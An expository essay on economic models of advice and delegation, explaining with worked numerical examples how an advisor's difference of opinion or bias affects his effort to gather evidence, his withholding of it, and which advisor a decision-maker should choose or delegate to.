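Suppose the head teacher has to decide how many minutes of homework to set each night, and a colleague advises her. Both want the amount that would help pupils most, and each loses the square of the distance between that amount and the one she sets. She thinks the best amount is about 60 minutes and he thinks it is about 80. Each one's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Each knows the other's opinion, but neither treats it as a reason to change their own.

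The colleague first decides how much effort to put into looking for a relevant study. More effort gives him a better chance of finding one, but she cannot observe his effort. If he finds a study, he sees its estimate of the best amount of homework, which also has a standard error of 20 minutes. He can then show her the study or say that he found nothing, but he cannot forge or alter a study. Finally, she sets the homework.

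### Why disagreement makes him search

If he shows her a study, she moves part of the way from her own opinion to the study's estimate. The fraction is

ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²),

where σ₀ (sigma) is the standard deviation of her prior and σ₁ is the study's standard error. Both are 20 here, so ρ (rho) is one half, and a study that recommends 90 minutes would lead her to set 75.

The colleague doesn't know what a study would find, but he believes the best amount is about 80 minutes, so he expects the estimate to be 80 on average. He therefore expects a study to move her from 60 to 70. If their opinions differ by d, he expects evidence to move her towards him by ρd on average. This is the *persuasion motive*. She, however, expects the estimate to be 60 on average, which would leave her view unchanged and bring his down to 70. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved a more general version of this result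 in *Information Validates the Prior*. Under certain conditions, a person expects better information to bring someone else's estimate closer to her own prior.

Without a study, the colleague thinks that the homework will be 20 minutes too short. With one, he will still want more than she sets, but only by (1 − ρ)d, or 10 minutes. The squared distance falls from 400 to 100, which is a gain of 300. Like any advisor, he also gains because a study reduces the uncertainty about the best amount, and this is worth ρσ₀², or 200. If she were certain to see whatever he found, his total gain from finding a study would be

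ρσ₀² + d² − (1 − ρ)²d².

That comes to 500, compared with 200 for a colleague who shares her opinion.

In fact she sees only what he chooses to show her, which gives him another reason to search. She knows that he would like to hide a study that recommends little homework. If he says he found nothing, she suspects he is hiding one and sets slightly less homework than she would have set without an advisor. Che and Kartik call this a *prejudicial effect*, although her inference is rational. It also affects an honest colleague who found nothing, and he can avoid it only by finding something to show her. A like-minded colleague has nothing to hide, so she doesn't become suspicious when he reports finding nothing.

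### What disagreement costs her

Suppose the colleague counts the effort needed for a chance e of finding a study as a loss of 200e²/(1 − e), a scaled-up version of the formula in one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples. Avoiding prejudice is worth about 130 to him, on top of the 500 above, so he has a 51 per cent chance of finding a study, compared with 29 per cent for a like-minded colleague.

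But he withholds any study that recommends between about 14 and 54 minutes. For example, showing her a study that recommends 40 would lead her to set 50 minutes. Given that study, he would want 60, and by staying silent he gets 57. He does reveal a study that recommends less than 14 minutes, because it would convince even him that 57 is far too much.

The last column of the table measures the benefit to her as a share of what she would gain if she always had a study. It uses her own beliefs about what studies are likely to find.

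| Difference of opinion | Chance that he finds a study | Share of studies he would withhold | Homework she sets if he is silent | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0% | 60 minutes | 29% |
| 10 minutes | 36% | 26% | 59 minutes | 35% |
| 20 minutes | 51% | 36% | 57 minutes | 40% |
| 40 minutes | 70% | 32% | 53 minutes | 48% |

The benefit grows much more slowly than the chance of finding a study, because an advisor who disagrees more does more damage by withholding. The share he withholds falls a little in the last row, because the decision-maker is by then so confident he has found something that staying silent hurts him a good deal.

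If the chance of finding a study were the same for everyone, she would do best with the like-minded colleague, who shows her everything, in line with the ally principle. But Che and Kartik prove that when effort matters and she can choose from advisors with many different opinions, some difference is always better than none. When the difference is small, the extra effort grows roughly with its square, while the loss from withholding grows roughly with its cube, because a colleague who disagrees only slightly withholds few studies, and these would hardly have changed her decision. The gain is therefore larger than the loss when the difference is small enough.

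The direction of the disagreement doesn't matter in this model, so a colleague who thought 40 minutes was best would search just as hard as one who thought 80. Direction can matter, though, when her uncertainty is lopsided.

### How much disagreement is best

In the example, the decision-maker's benefit keeps growing as her advisor's opinion moves further from hers, and it reaches 63 per cent for a colleague who differs from her by 80 minutes. If she always sees what her advisor finds, she should choose the most extreme one available. Che and Kartik do not prove that the best advisor disagrees moderately.

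Che and Kartik argue that an advisor whose opinion is very different from the decision-maker's becomes less attractive if she tends to dismiss surprising evidence. She might do this because of *confirmatory bias*, the habit of reading unclear evidence as support for what one already thinks. Such an advisor expects his findings to surprise her, and if he also expects her to ignore them, he has less reason to search. The same can happen if she is rational but unsure of his competence, because she will then attribute a surprising result partly to his mistakes.

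This suggests that a leader should tolerate larger differences of opinion in advisors with an established record than in newcomers. Some difference is still better than none, as long as the bias or the doubt about competence is not too great. But Che and Kartik only sketch these extensions of their model and don't work out how large the best difference would be.

### Different aims instead of different opinions

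Suppose the colleague agrees that 60 minutes is probably best for pupils but, for reasons of his own, always wants 20 minutes more than whatever is best for them. He has no persuasion motive, because he expects a study to point to 60 on average, which would leave him 20 minutes short of what he wants, just as he would be without a study. If she is certain to see his findings, a study is worth only 200 to him, the same as to an ally, however large his bias.

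If the biased advisor can hide his findings, he still wants to avoid the decision-maker's suspicion, so he searches somewhat harder than an ally. But for small biases, the gain from this extra searching is of the same order as the loss from withholding, so the argument that a little difference always helps no longer holds. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, the decision-maker first does worse and then better as the advisor's bias grows from zero, and she prefers him to an ally only if his bias is very large, at about twice the standard deviation of her prior.

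An advisor can have both kinds of bias. When she sees all his findings, the two biases together add the term 2ρbd to his gain, where b is how much more he wants than is best for pupils. Suppose b is 10 minutes. A study is then worth 700 to him if he believes that 80 minutes is best, but only 300 if he believes that 40 is best. Che and Kartik call the first advisor a *zealot*, because he expects the evidence to support what he wants, and the second a *skeptic*.

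The skeptic's one advantage is that he never withholds anything. After he sees a study, his estimate of the best amount is 10 minutes lower than the decision-maker's, but he wants 10 minutes more than the best amount, so he agrees with her decision exactly. By choosing advisors whose two biases cancel out in this way, she can increase the difference of opinion without losing information. In the homework example, an advisor who believes that 100 minutes is best but wants 20 less than the best amount gives her 50 per cent of the possible benefit, compared with 48 per cent from one with the same opinion and no such preference. However, she would have to find someone with exactly the right combination of opinion and preference.

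### Letting the advisor decide

Managers often give people more authority in the hope that they will take more initiative. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole formalized the reasoning in 1997. An agent whose boss may overrule him has less reason to gather information than one who can use it as he likes. Che and Kartik accept this but add an opposing effect, which they call *complacency*.

Suppose the head teacher lets the colleague set the homework, and both of them see any study he finds. If he finds one, he gains 100 because he no longer has to accept 10 minutes less than he wants. If he finds nothing, he gains 400 because he can set 80 minutes instead of accepting 60. Finding a study is therefore worth 300 less to him than before. He no longer has a motive to persuade her, and his chance of finding a study drops from 47 per cent to 29, the same as the like-minded colleague's. She gets less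 effort from him and also has to live with his decisions.

Aghion and Tirole did not find this effect because in their model both sides would choose no project if nobody learned anything. When the search fails, it therefore makes no difference who has authority.

To match their model more closely, Che and Kartik also let the decision-maker search for evidence herself. If she delegates the decision to the advisor, she searches harder and he searches less. She always prefers to keep the decision if both of them see whatever evidence either one finds. If the two differ in aims instead of opinions, delegation doesn't change how hard they search, but she still prefers to decide because she dislikes the choices he would make.

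When an advisor can hide evidence, Che and Kartik cannot say whether the decision-maker should delegate to him, because his ability to withhold a study already gives him some control over the decision. If she can also choose the advisor, the best person to delegate to is someone like-minded, but she does better still by hiring someone who disagrees slightly and keeping the decision herself. Selecting an expert is a different problem in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, because experts there make the decision as well as search for information, and their opinions affect what they choose to learn.

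Dessein's argument for delegation applies to an advisor who has his information from the start. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) found that advice can often outperform delegation when the advisor has to acquire the information. They also found that a biased expert's advice may lead to more precise decisions than the decision-maker's own research, even if the expert is no better at research.

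### Yes-or-no decisions

Disagreement can also make an advisor lazier. In *Producing and Manipulating Information*, Dur and Swank (2003) studied a policy-maker who chooses between a project and the status quo, as in Letterie and Swank's model. Her advisor can work to improve his information, but he never knows whether what he has learned is genuine or noise, and she cannot check it.

An advisor who strongly favours or opposes the project makes little effort, because he is unlikely to learn anything that would change his recommendation. A neutral advisor makes the most effort, since even weak information can change his mind. But the policy-maker can rely most on the judgement of an advisor who shares her leaning. Dur and Swank find that her best choice is a compromise, an advisor who leans the same way but less strongly. If she has no leaning, she should choose a neutral advisor.

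Che and Kartik's conclusion changes completely if the advisor's effort determines whether he finds conclusive evidence, and the decision-maker sees whatever he finds. She then doesn't have to trust his judgement, so only his effort matters, and he works hardest if he is biased against the option she would choose by default.

The table applies both versions to the earlier project, which the policy-maker expects to be worth 4 and whose uncertain part is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. For the unverifiable version, it uses an assumed marginal cost of 0.5π/(1 − π) for raising π, the chance that the advisor's information is genuine.

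| Advisor's leaning | Chance that his information is genuine, if she cannot check it | Value of that advice to her | His gain from finding conclusive evidence that she will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (enthusiast) | He makes no effort | 0 | −0.3 |
| 4 (ally) | 79% | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 0 (neutral) | 83% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| −4 (opponent) | He makes no effort | 0 | 3.3 |

When she cannot check the advice, the opponent makes no effort because he knows she would ignore him. Her best choice is an advisor with a leaning of about 3.4, but his advice is worth only 0.50 to her, barely more than an ally's. In this example, at least, she gains little by choosing someone more neutral than herself.

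Seeing the evidence changes the decision-maker's choice 30 per cent of the time, always by stopping the project. The opponent most wants the project stopped, so he gains almost four times as much from finding evidence as the ally does. The enthusiast would rather not look for evidence. Even if the opponent hid evidence in favour of the project, the decision-maker would lose nothing, because she goes ahead unless he shows her a reason to stop. The opposed source in Charness and colleagues' experiment was useful for the same reason under bias by omission.

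A difference in aims is enough to motivate this opponent. The policy-maker will undertake the project if she learns nothing, so evidence can only help him or leave her decision unchanged. In the homework example, evidence could move the decision in either direction, so an advisor is motivated only if he believes it will favor him.

### One expert or two

In *Costly Expertise*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) also studied a yes-or-no decision in which everyone sees the results of the research but not the effort behind it. A project is equally likely to be good or bad. The decision-maker leans against it and will approve it only if she is sufficiently sure it is good. An expert can pay for a test, and the more he pays, the more likely the result is to be right.

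If she hires one expert and follows his result, his leaning has no effect on his effort. A more accurate test reduces wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections equally. An expert who minds one kind of mistake more minds the other kind less, so every expert has an equally strong reason to make the test accurate. This depends on the project being equally likely to be good or bad. If it is more likely to be good, for example, she should hire an expert who minds only wrongful rejections.

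For many cost functions, she does better by consulting two experts in turn. She rejects the project if the first expert's result is bad, and otherwise asks the second and follows his result, so she approves only if both results are good. Both experts should be as biased against her as possible, meaning they mind only wrongful rejections. A good first result means the project is probably good, so an inaccurate second test would mostly cause wrongful rejections, and the expert who minds these most will work hardest to prevent them.

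With Gerardi and Yariv's illustrative cost function, and with effort fairly easy (k = 3), a single expert's result is right 80 per cent of the time. Two experts' results are right 78 and 85 per cent of the time, and if both results are good, the project is 95 per cent likely to be good. One expert would therefore be no use to a decision-maker who needs to be 90 per cent sure, but two could persuade her. If she needs to be more than 95 per cent sure, she should hire nobody, because the experts know they cannot persuade her and will not make the effort.

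The results can be quite different if experts can hide what they find. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), each expert searches less when the others search more, under certain assumptions about what the experts want the decision-maker to believe.

### Pay, forgery and known opinions

Che and Kartik assume that the decision-maker cannot pay for effort or evidence. This is realistic for a minister advised by civil servants, or for a scientist trying to convince the public, but less so for a company that hires consultants. *Buying Opinions* (2022) shows that a suitable contract can make an agent acquire whatever information his employer wants and report it truthfully, even if she cannot observe how he learned it. She then doesn't need to choose someone who disagrees with her. But the contract may have to impose penalties. If the agent cannot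 be made to pay them and has poor alternatives to the job, the employer can no longer acquire the information efficiently. Disagreement is therefore most useful for motivating advisors when contracts are weak.

Even without performance pay, a decision-maker may have to offer a fixed fee to get an advisor to take the job. An advisor who disagrees with her may ask for a higher fee because he works harder and likes her decisions less. Che and Kartik show that some difference of opinion is still worth paying for if she cares more about the decision, relative to money, than he does. It is also worth paying for if he expects her to replace him with someone closer to her view, because he will then accept less money to keep that person out. Their proof covers only cases in which he cannot or would not withhold evidence.

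The assumption that the advisor cannot forge evidence matters more. Che and Kartik suggest that their argument would survive if he could distort a study but faced some penalty for it, as long as precise studies were harder to distort. The decision-maker would trust an opponent's weak evidence less, so he would have a reason to look for stronger evidence. But if he can say anything without penalty, Dur and Swank's first result is the better guide for yes-or-no decisions, and a strong opponent is useless.

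Finally, each side has to know the other's opinion and keep its own. If the colleague wants more homework because he has read something that she hasn't, his disagreement is evidence, and she should shift her opinion towards his before he starts searching. They would then disagree less, and he would have less reason to work. Che and Kartik's model is about disagreements that remain after the two sides have discussed their reasons, as they may between people with different training or experience.

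A decision-maker could also pretend to disagree with an ally. Che and Kartik suggest that playing devil's advocate can make the ally look for better arguments, but only if he doesn't already know what she thinks. A head teacher who has praised long homework for years will not get her allies to work much harder by questioning it.

### Evidence on effort and disagreement

The closest experiment to Che and Kartik's model is about voting rather than advice. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, asked whether people want their group to have more information when they disagree with the other members. In their theory, a person wants the information more if she disagrees with the group beforehand, because the group would otherwise choose something she dislikes, and less if they would still disagree afterwards. The persuasion motive has the same structure,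 since the advisor's gain is the squared disagreement he expects without evidence minus the squared disagreement he expects with it.

Figueroa and colleagues illustrate this with a new policy that is equally likely to gain a voter 6 or lose her 1. She favours it, and if she were deciding alone, she would pay up to 0.5 to learn the outcome before choosing. If the rest of her group would reject the policy without this information but agree with her after seeing it, she would pay up to 3. If they would adopt the policy whatever the information showed, she would pay nothing.

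The researchers recruited 159 students in Colombia and put each in a group with two computer players. The group chose by majority between a safe payment of 10 tokens and an option whose payment depended on a hidden signal. Before the vote, the student alone decided whether the group would see the signal. In the first round, the computer players had the same payoffs as the student, so the researchers could measure how much the signal was worth to her. In the next three rounds, they offered her the signal at that price, but the computer players' payoffs might differ from hers.

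Among the 80 students for whom the signal could change their own preferred option, disagreement beforehand raised the share who bought it by 42 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 20 to 65. Disagreement that would remain afterwards lowered the share by 16 to 20 points, depending on the signal. Both effects fit the theory. Among the other 79 students, who would prefer the same option regardless of the signal, neither kind of disagreement had a clear effect, though the theory predicts one. People may overlook the chance to persuade others when they have nothing to learn themselves. If so, relying on an opponent who is already certain would be a problem, because he most needs to see that evidence could change someone else's mind.

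The experiment supports the idea that people pay for information that will persuade others, but it differs from Che and Kartik's model in important ways. The students disagreed with the computer players because their payoffs differed, not because they held different beliefs. They could not hide the signal, so the experiment does not test for prejudice or withholding. They also paid a set price for information they were sure to receive, instead of working for a chance of finding it.

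*Information gatekeepers* reports an experiment in which two adversaries could pay for public evidence to influence a decision-maker. They behaved much as the theory predicts, making mistakes 15 per cent of the time. They were more likely to buy too much evidence than too little, with error rates of 39 and 8 per cent. This suggests that people with a stake in a decision will spend money, perhaps too much, to persuade, but the experiment did not compare adversaries with allies.

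Che and Kartik offer one piece of evidence from outside the laboratory, a simple regression in which the US Supreme Court's majority opinions tend to be longer when more judges dissent. We would expect this if disagreement made judges work harder to persuade. But difficult cases probably cause both long opinions and dissents, and a majority may need more pages to answer the dissenters' arguments.

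## Contrarian or conformist: Evans and Reiche's comparison

A decision-maker who cannot find an ally may still be able to choose which way her advisor is biased. For example, a minister who intends to approve a new drug may find that every specialist is either somewhat keener on new drugs than she is or somewhat more cautious. Evans and Reiche (2023), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, asked whether a decision-maker should consult a *conformist*, who is biased towards her default, or a *contrarian*, who is biased against it. They found that the answer depends on the shape of her prior, what the expert can learn, and whether she can check his evidence.

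A specialist who mildly favours the drug is a contrarian to a minister who strongly favours it, so a contrarian need not be an opponent. In the earlier example of a project worth 4 on average to a policy-maker, the neutral advisor was a contrarian and the enthusiast was a conformist. Their preferences were equally far from hers. They were equally useful to her only because every value within the project's range was equally likely.

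### When the expert knows the answer

Evans and Reiche's first result is for a fully informed expert and a symmetric prior. The conformist is better if the prior has one peak, with the most likely values in the middle, and the contrarian is better if it has two peaks, with the most likely values on either side.

A fully informed expert gives bad advice only about close decisions. If a project is excellent or terrible, a modest bias won't change what he recommends. A conformist approves some projects that are slightly bad for the decision-maker, and a contrarian rejects some that are slightly good. She should prefer the expert whose mistakes are rarer, and which expert that is depends on the shape of the prior.

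Suppose the project is worth v to her, where v is somewhere between −6 and 14 and averages 4, so she would go ahead without advice. Both experts know v and have a bias of 2. The conformist recommends the project if v is at least −2, and the contrarian only if v is at least 2. If f(v) is the height of the prior at v, their mistakes cost her, on average,

∫ from −2 to 0 of (−v)f(v) dv for the conformist, and ∫ from 0 to 2 of v f(v) dv for the contrarian.

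An example of a prior with one peak is f(v) = (10 − |v − 4|)/100, which is highest at 4 and falls steadily to zero at −6 and 14. The peak is on the good side of the break-even point, so slightly good projects are more common than slightly bad ones. The contrarian wrongly rejects 14 per cent of projects, while the conformist wrongly approves 10 per cent.

For a prior with two peaks, let f(v) be |v − 4|/100, which is zero at 4 and highest at −6 and 14. The break-even point now lies between the peak at −6 and the dip at 4, so slightly bad projects are more common than slightly good ones. The conformist still wrongly approves 10 per cent of projects, but the contrarian wrongly rejects only 6 per cent.

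| Prior | Conformist's mistakes | Contrarian's mistakes | Value of an ally's advice | Value of the conformist's | Value of the contrarian's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 10% | 14% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Flat | 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two peaks | 10% | 6% | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.39 |

The differences are small here because the biases are small. If both experts had a bias of 4, the contrarian's advice would be worth 1.33 with two peaks and the conformist's 0.91. With one peak, the conformist's advice would be worth 0.09, and the decision-maker would ignore the contrarian because he would reject too many good projects. An ally is best in every row, so this result only helps her choose between two biased experts.

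The result in this example also depends on where the peaks are. If the decision-maker were so keen on the project that even the lower peak lay above the break-even point, slightly good projects would again be more common than slightly bad ones, and she would do better with a conformist with a small bias.

Routine decisions often resemble the case with one peak. A town council inclined to resurface another road has seen many similar jobs, so the benefit will probably be close to the usual one. A conformist engineer will object only to the rare job that is clearly a waste of money, while a contrarian will also object to many that are barely worthwhile.

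A drug company that wants to buy a small firm with a single drug in its final trial faces something closer to the case with two peaks. The firm will be worth a great deal if the drug works and very little if it fails. An expert who knows which will happen can be quite hostile to the purchase and still give good advice, because few of the possible outcomes are close enough to break-even for his bias to matter.

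A fully informed expert who cares about the outcome won't call a disastrous project good just because he leans towards projects. The sources in the experiments on coloured balls, by contrast, made false reports at a fixed rate, however much harm the mistake would do. This difference can explain why the like-minded source was better there when both sources were equally prone to false reports, even though the truth could take only two values, which is like an extreme prior with two peaks.

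Evans and Reiche get the same ranking when the expert starts without information but can easily acquire detailed information. He then learns nearly everything that could affect his recommendation, so he is in almost the same position as an expert who was informed from the start.

### When the expert can learn only roughly

An expert can often get only a rough indication, such as whether a pilot study succeeds or fails. Evans and Reiche find that in such cases a contrarian acquires more information on average and is therefore better.

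Under the flat prior, the project is worth 4 on average to the decision-maker. If a test can show only whether it is worth more or less than that, the project is worth 9 to her on average after a good result and −1 after a bad one. She would therefore like to stop it after a bad result. The conformist values every project at 2 more than she does. Even after a bad result, it would be worth 1 to him, so he would recommend it anyway and has no reason to run the test. The contrarian values every project at 2 less than she does, so after a bad result it would be worth −3 to him. The test gives him a one-in-two chance of avoiding that loss, so he will run it if it costs him less than 1.5.

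An ally would run the test only if it cost less than 0.5. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the contrarian runs the test 75 per cent of the time, the ally 25 per cent and the conformist never. In this case, the contrarian is three times as valuable to the decision-maker as the ally.

The contrarian works harder because he is closer to being undecided. His effort would be greatest with a bias of 4, which would leave him completely undecided. With a bias of 8, he would be against the project before the test and would again run it only if it cost less than 0.5. If it did, he would still report the result honestly, because a good result would make the project worth 1 even to him. Rough information gives him less room to act on his bias. When he knows the project's exact value, he also rejects many projects that she would like, so she ignores him.

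*Optimally Biased Expertise* reaches a similar conclusion about experts who share the decision-maker's aims but hold a different prior. In its example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Suppose she is 70 per cent sure that the first is right, and a right choice is worth 1 to everyone. A minister who is equally sure expects to gain 0.3 from learning the truth, while an undecided one expects to gain 0.5. If the effort of learning the truth is equivalent to a loss of 0.4, only the undecided minister will make it.

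That calculation favours a completely undecided minister because he learns either everything or nothing. In the paper's main model, the expert can also choose what kind of information to look for, and his prior affects that choice. The president then does best with an expert who leans the same way as she does, but less strongly. If she is 70 per cent sure, he should be about 60 per cent sure. By Evans and Reiche's standard, he is a mild contrarian. The same expert is best whether he makes the decision or only recommends one.

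The paper also questions whether a strongly opposed expert would work harder, as he does in Che and Kartik's model. That expert can choose only how hard to search. The paper suggests that if he could also choose what to look for, he would probably acquire different information, chosen to persuade, rather than more information.

A contrarian may also take longer. In *Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025), an expert looks for conclusive evidence about which of two decisions is right, and searching delays the decision. He usually looks for evidence against whichever one currently seems more likely to be right. The longer he finds none, the more confident he becomes, and eventually he stops searching and acts.

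Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the advisor and a wrong one −1, and he gets an extra 0.2 if his favourite is chosen, whether or not it is right. If he discounts the future at the same rate as evidence arrives, Evans and Reiche's formulas imply that he will settle for his favourite once he is 68 per cent sure it is right, but will accept the alternative only when he is 76 per cent sure. So if the decision-maker's likely choice is also the advisor's favourite, he investigates hastily. If he favours the other option, he is more thorough, but he may keep searching after she would rather have decided.

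### When she can check the evidence

Evans and Reiche also find that a contrarian is better if information is verifiable, because he has less incentive to hide evidence against the default. A conformist likes the default, so he gains by hiding evidence that counts slightly against it, whereas a contrarian wants the decision-maker to see that evidence. The contrarian may hide evidence in favour of the default, but that does her no harm, as with bias by omission.

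Suppose both experts in the example with one peak now hold documents that prove what the project is worth. The contrarian shows the decision-maker the documents whenever the project is worth less than 2 to her. She stops it only if it is worth less than 0, so she makes the right decision every time, and his advice is worth 0.36, as much as an ally's. The conformist still hides the documents when the project is slightly bad, and his advice is still worth 0.27.

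Which advisor is better therefore depends on whether the decision-maker can verify the evidence. A council inclined to resurface a road should prefer the conformist engineer if it has to rely on his opinion, but the contrarian if it can see the survey and the estimates. In the second case, it also needn't worry much about how strong the contrarian's bias is, provided he has the documents and cannot alter them.

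### Dissent and groupthink

Evans and Reiche list groupthink as a keyword for their paper, and their results bear on a familiar argument for dissent. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in 1972 to explain why groups of able people sometimes adopt terrible policies. His main principle, quoted in Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, is that the more friendly and united a policy-making group is, "the greater the danger that independent critical thinking will be replaced by groupthink". Members keep their doubts to themselves to protect the group's unity. The usual remedies are to invite outsiders, encourage objections and appoint a devil's advocate.

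One of Janis's main cases was the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The American planners hoped that a landing by about 1,400 Cuban exiles would help set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. If it did not, the exiles would face a much larger army. These two possible outcomes resemble a prior with two peaks, and the president's advisors had only rough information about how Cubans would react. Both features favour a contrarian under Evans and Reiche's results.

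For Janis, groupthink is a failure of reasoning under social pressure, and a dissenter helps by breaking the pressure to agree. In *Tell It Like It Is*, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues (2014) call the alternative that came out of this research "vigilant problem-solving". Evans and Reiche's argument doesn't depend on a group or on faulty reasoning. They argue that a contrarian is useful to a perfectly rational decision-maker because of what the contrarian chooses to learn and reveal, or because his bias leads to fewer mistakes than a conformist's.

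Evans and Reiche also identify a case in which the usual advice to seek dissent is wrong. A leader does better with an expert biased towards her plan if he is well informed, the prior has a single peak and nobody can check what he says. A contrarian would talk her out of too many sound decisions, or she would learn to ignore him. Calls for more dissent rarely make an exception for routine decisions of this kind.

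This does not refute Janis, because a lone expert cannot suffer from groupthink. A contrarian might be the best advisor in theory and still keep quiet in a meeting where everyone else agrees. But the evidence for groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis relied largely on historical cases, and later experiments adequately tested only a few of the 24 variables in his model, with mixed results.

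### Choosing in practice

To use these results, a decision-maker must know which way each expert is biased. In the example, this matters little if the biases are small, since she should follow either expert's advice. But suppose the prior has one peak, both experts have a bias of 4, and she cannot tell them apart. The conformist objects to 2 per cent of projects and the contrarian to half of them, so an objection almost certainly comes from the contrarian. She will therefore ignore it, and so miss the conformist's rare and valuable warnings too. *Choosing Political Advisers* studies a related problem, in which a leader must choose between a competent advisor of uncertain loyalty and a loyal one of unknown competence.

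Experts also differ in competence. With two peaks and a bias of 2, the contrarian's advantage disappears if he is uninformed one time in 25 while the conformist always knows the answer. With one peak, the conformist could be uninformed almost one time in five and still be the better choice. Opposite biases can also differ in size. Montanari and Nunnari suggest that rival pollsters may be equally prone to favour their own side, but that news outlets with opposite leanings often differ in how far they can be trusted.

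The examples also assume that she listens whenever listening would help her. If she expects the contrarian not to run the test, she will ignore him, and he then has no reason to run it. A leader who wants a contrarian to run the test has to convince him that a bad result would stop her.

The decision-maker may be able to consult more than one expert, but adding one with the opposite bias does not always help her. In *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee show that experts with opposed aims make the best panel only if they are likely enough to be informed, or uninformed, at the same time.

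The best direction of bias can also change when the expert has to get his information from someone with a stake in the decision. In *Good cop-bad cop*, Ispano and Vida (2022) study a decision-maker who sends an interrogator to question a suspect. The ideal interrogator is always biased. The decision-maker can do better still by choosing the interrogator based on the evidence, with one more lenient than she is when it is weak and one tougher than she is when it is strong. If she would otherwise release the suspect on weak evidence and convict on strong evidence, the better interrogator is a conformist in both cases.

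## Handing the decision to a biased agent

The ally principle began as a claim about delegation, but the argument for it assumes that the agent already knows the facts. If the agent first has to learn them, the decision-maker may do better with one who disagrees with her, even though she is letting him decide.

### Delegating to an agent who knows the facts

When a decision-maker lets an agent choose from a set of permitted options, it is as if she asked for his advice after promising how she would respond to each possible message. In Crawford and Sobel's budget example, where the right budget can be anything from 0 to 1 and an informed official wants b more, her best rule is to permit any budget up to 1 − b. Her average squared error is then

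b² − 4b³/3.

With b at 0.05, her expected loss with the cap is 0.0023, compared with 0.0025 if she sets no cap and 0.016 if he only advises her. The cap falls as the bias grows, and once b reaches one half she does just as well deciding for herself. Both versions of the ally principle therefore hold: she should choose the available agent whose preferences are closest to hers, and give a closer agent more freedom.

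Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that the second version holds only if the right budget can take any value. Suppose instead that it is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If the official's bias is below one half, she can offer him these two budgets and he will choose correctly. If his bias is 0.6, he will choose 1 even when 0 is right, because he wants 0.6 and 1 is closer. She does best to offer 0.1 and 1.1, which makes him just willing to choose the lower budget when the right budget is 0. An official with a bias of 0.7 still gets two options, but they are 0.2 and 1.2.

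The first version of the principle still holds, because her average squared error is 0.01 with the first official and 0.04 with the second. Anesi and Seidmann prove that she prefers the less biased agent no matter how many values the right budget can take. Small increases in bias usually just shift the permitted options upwards, and only larger increases reduce their number.

They also found that a decision-maker may prefer the less competent of two equally biased agents. If the right budget is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 and the bias is 0.4, an agent who knows the exact budget leaves her with an average squared error of 0.042. An agent who knows only whether it is in the upper or lower half leaves her with 0.032. The two halves are further apart on average than neighboring budgets are, so the second agent's bias is less likely to make him treat one case as the other.

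### Making ignorance unpleasant

An agent who starts out knowing no more than the decision-maker needs a reason to learn. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) studies an agent whose effort determines his chance of discovering the truth. If he fails, he learns nothing. The decision-maker sees neither his effort nor what he finds, but she can choose which decisions he may make.

If the agent's bias is small, the decision-maker's best rule caps high decisions and forbids a range around the decision he would make if he learned nothing. An official with a bias of 0.03 who knows nothing about the right budget wants to set 0.53. If she forbids everything between 0.43 and 0.63, he has to settle for one end of the gap, and both are 0.10 away from what he wants. If he learns the right budget, the one he wants will usually be outside the gap, so the gap gives him more reason to learn. The cap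 is higher than it would be for an official who already knew the right budget, because being allowed to set a large budget when one is needed also gives him a reason to learn.

The gap also hurts the decision-maker whenever the official learns nothing. In that case, she and an unbiased official both want 0.50, so she cannot forbid his favourite without forbidding her own. When he is biased, she can forbid his favourite and still allow an option fairly close to hers. The table assumes that achieving a probability e of learning the truth reduces his payoff by 0.08[(1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e], and that he chooses the lower end of the gap, which she prefers. It omits the cap, which would make hardly any difference with such a small bias.

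| Official's bias | Forbidden budgets | Chance that he learns the truth | Budget if he learns nothing | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 65% | 0.50 | 0.0294 |
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 69% | 0.40 | 0.0298 |
| 0.03 | None | 65% | 0.53 | 0.0303 |
| 0.03 | 0.43 to 0.63 | 69% | 0.43 | 0.0288 |

A gap this wide does more harm than good when the official is unbiased, but with the biased official it makes her slightly better off than she would be if she left any official in the table free.

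A bias helps only if learning is fairly easy. To see why, suppose she forbids everything within a small distance g of an unbiased official's favourite. This adds g² to the loss when he learns nothing, and much less when he learns the truth. He responds by raising his chance of learning by about g²/c″(e₀), where c is the cost of his effort and e₀ is his chance of learning if she leaves him free. Each unit of that increase is worth c′(e₀) to both of them, because he works until the value of learning equals its marginal cost. She bears the extra loss with probability 1 − e₀, so a small gap pays if

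c′(e₀)/c″(e₀) > 1 − e₀.

Ball and Gao prove that when this condition holds, and the more likely decisions are spread symmetrically around the average, she strictly prefers some small bias to none. If she raises all the permitted budgets by the official's bias, b, he faces the same problem as an unbiased official and works just as hard. When he learns nothing, he chooses a budget closer to hers, and her gain is proportional to b. When he learns the truth, his budget is too high by b, but she loses only b². With the cost function in the table, the condition holds if an unbiased official would learn the truth at least 63 per cent of the time. The official in the table would do so 65 per cent of the time.

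Both the helpful bias and the gain from it are small. In Ball and Gao's worked example, which uses the same kind of cost function, the best bias is at most about 0.045, although delegating to an informed official is worthwhile for any bias below 0.5. In the table, the biased official reduces her average squared error by only about 2 per cent.

She also has to enforce the rule. When the official learns nothing, he sets 0.43, although both of them would prefer 0.50. If he expects her to relent and allow 0.50, the gap gives him much less reason to learn. A government department with fixed procedures may be able to enforce such a rule, but a manager who can be persuaded to make exceptions probably can't.

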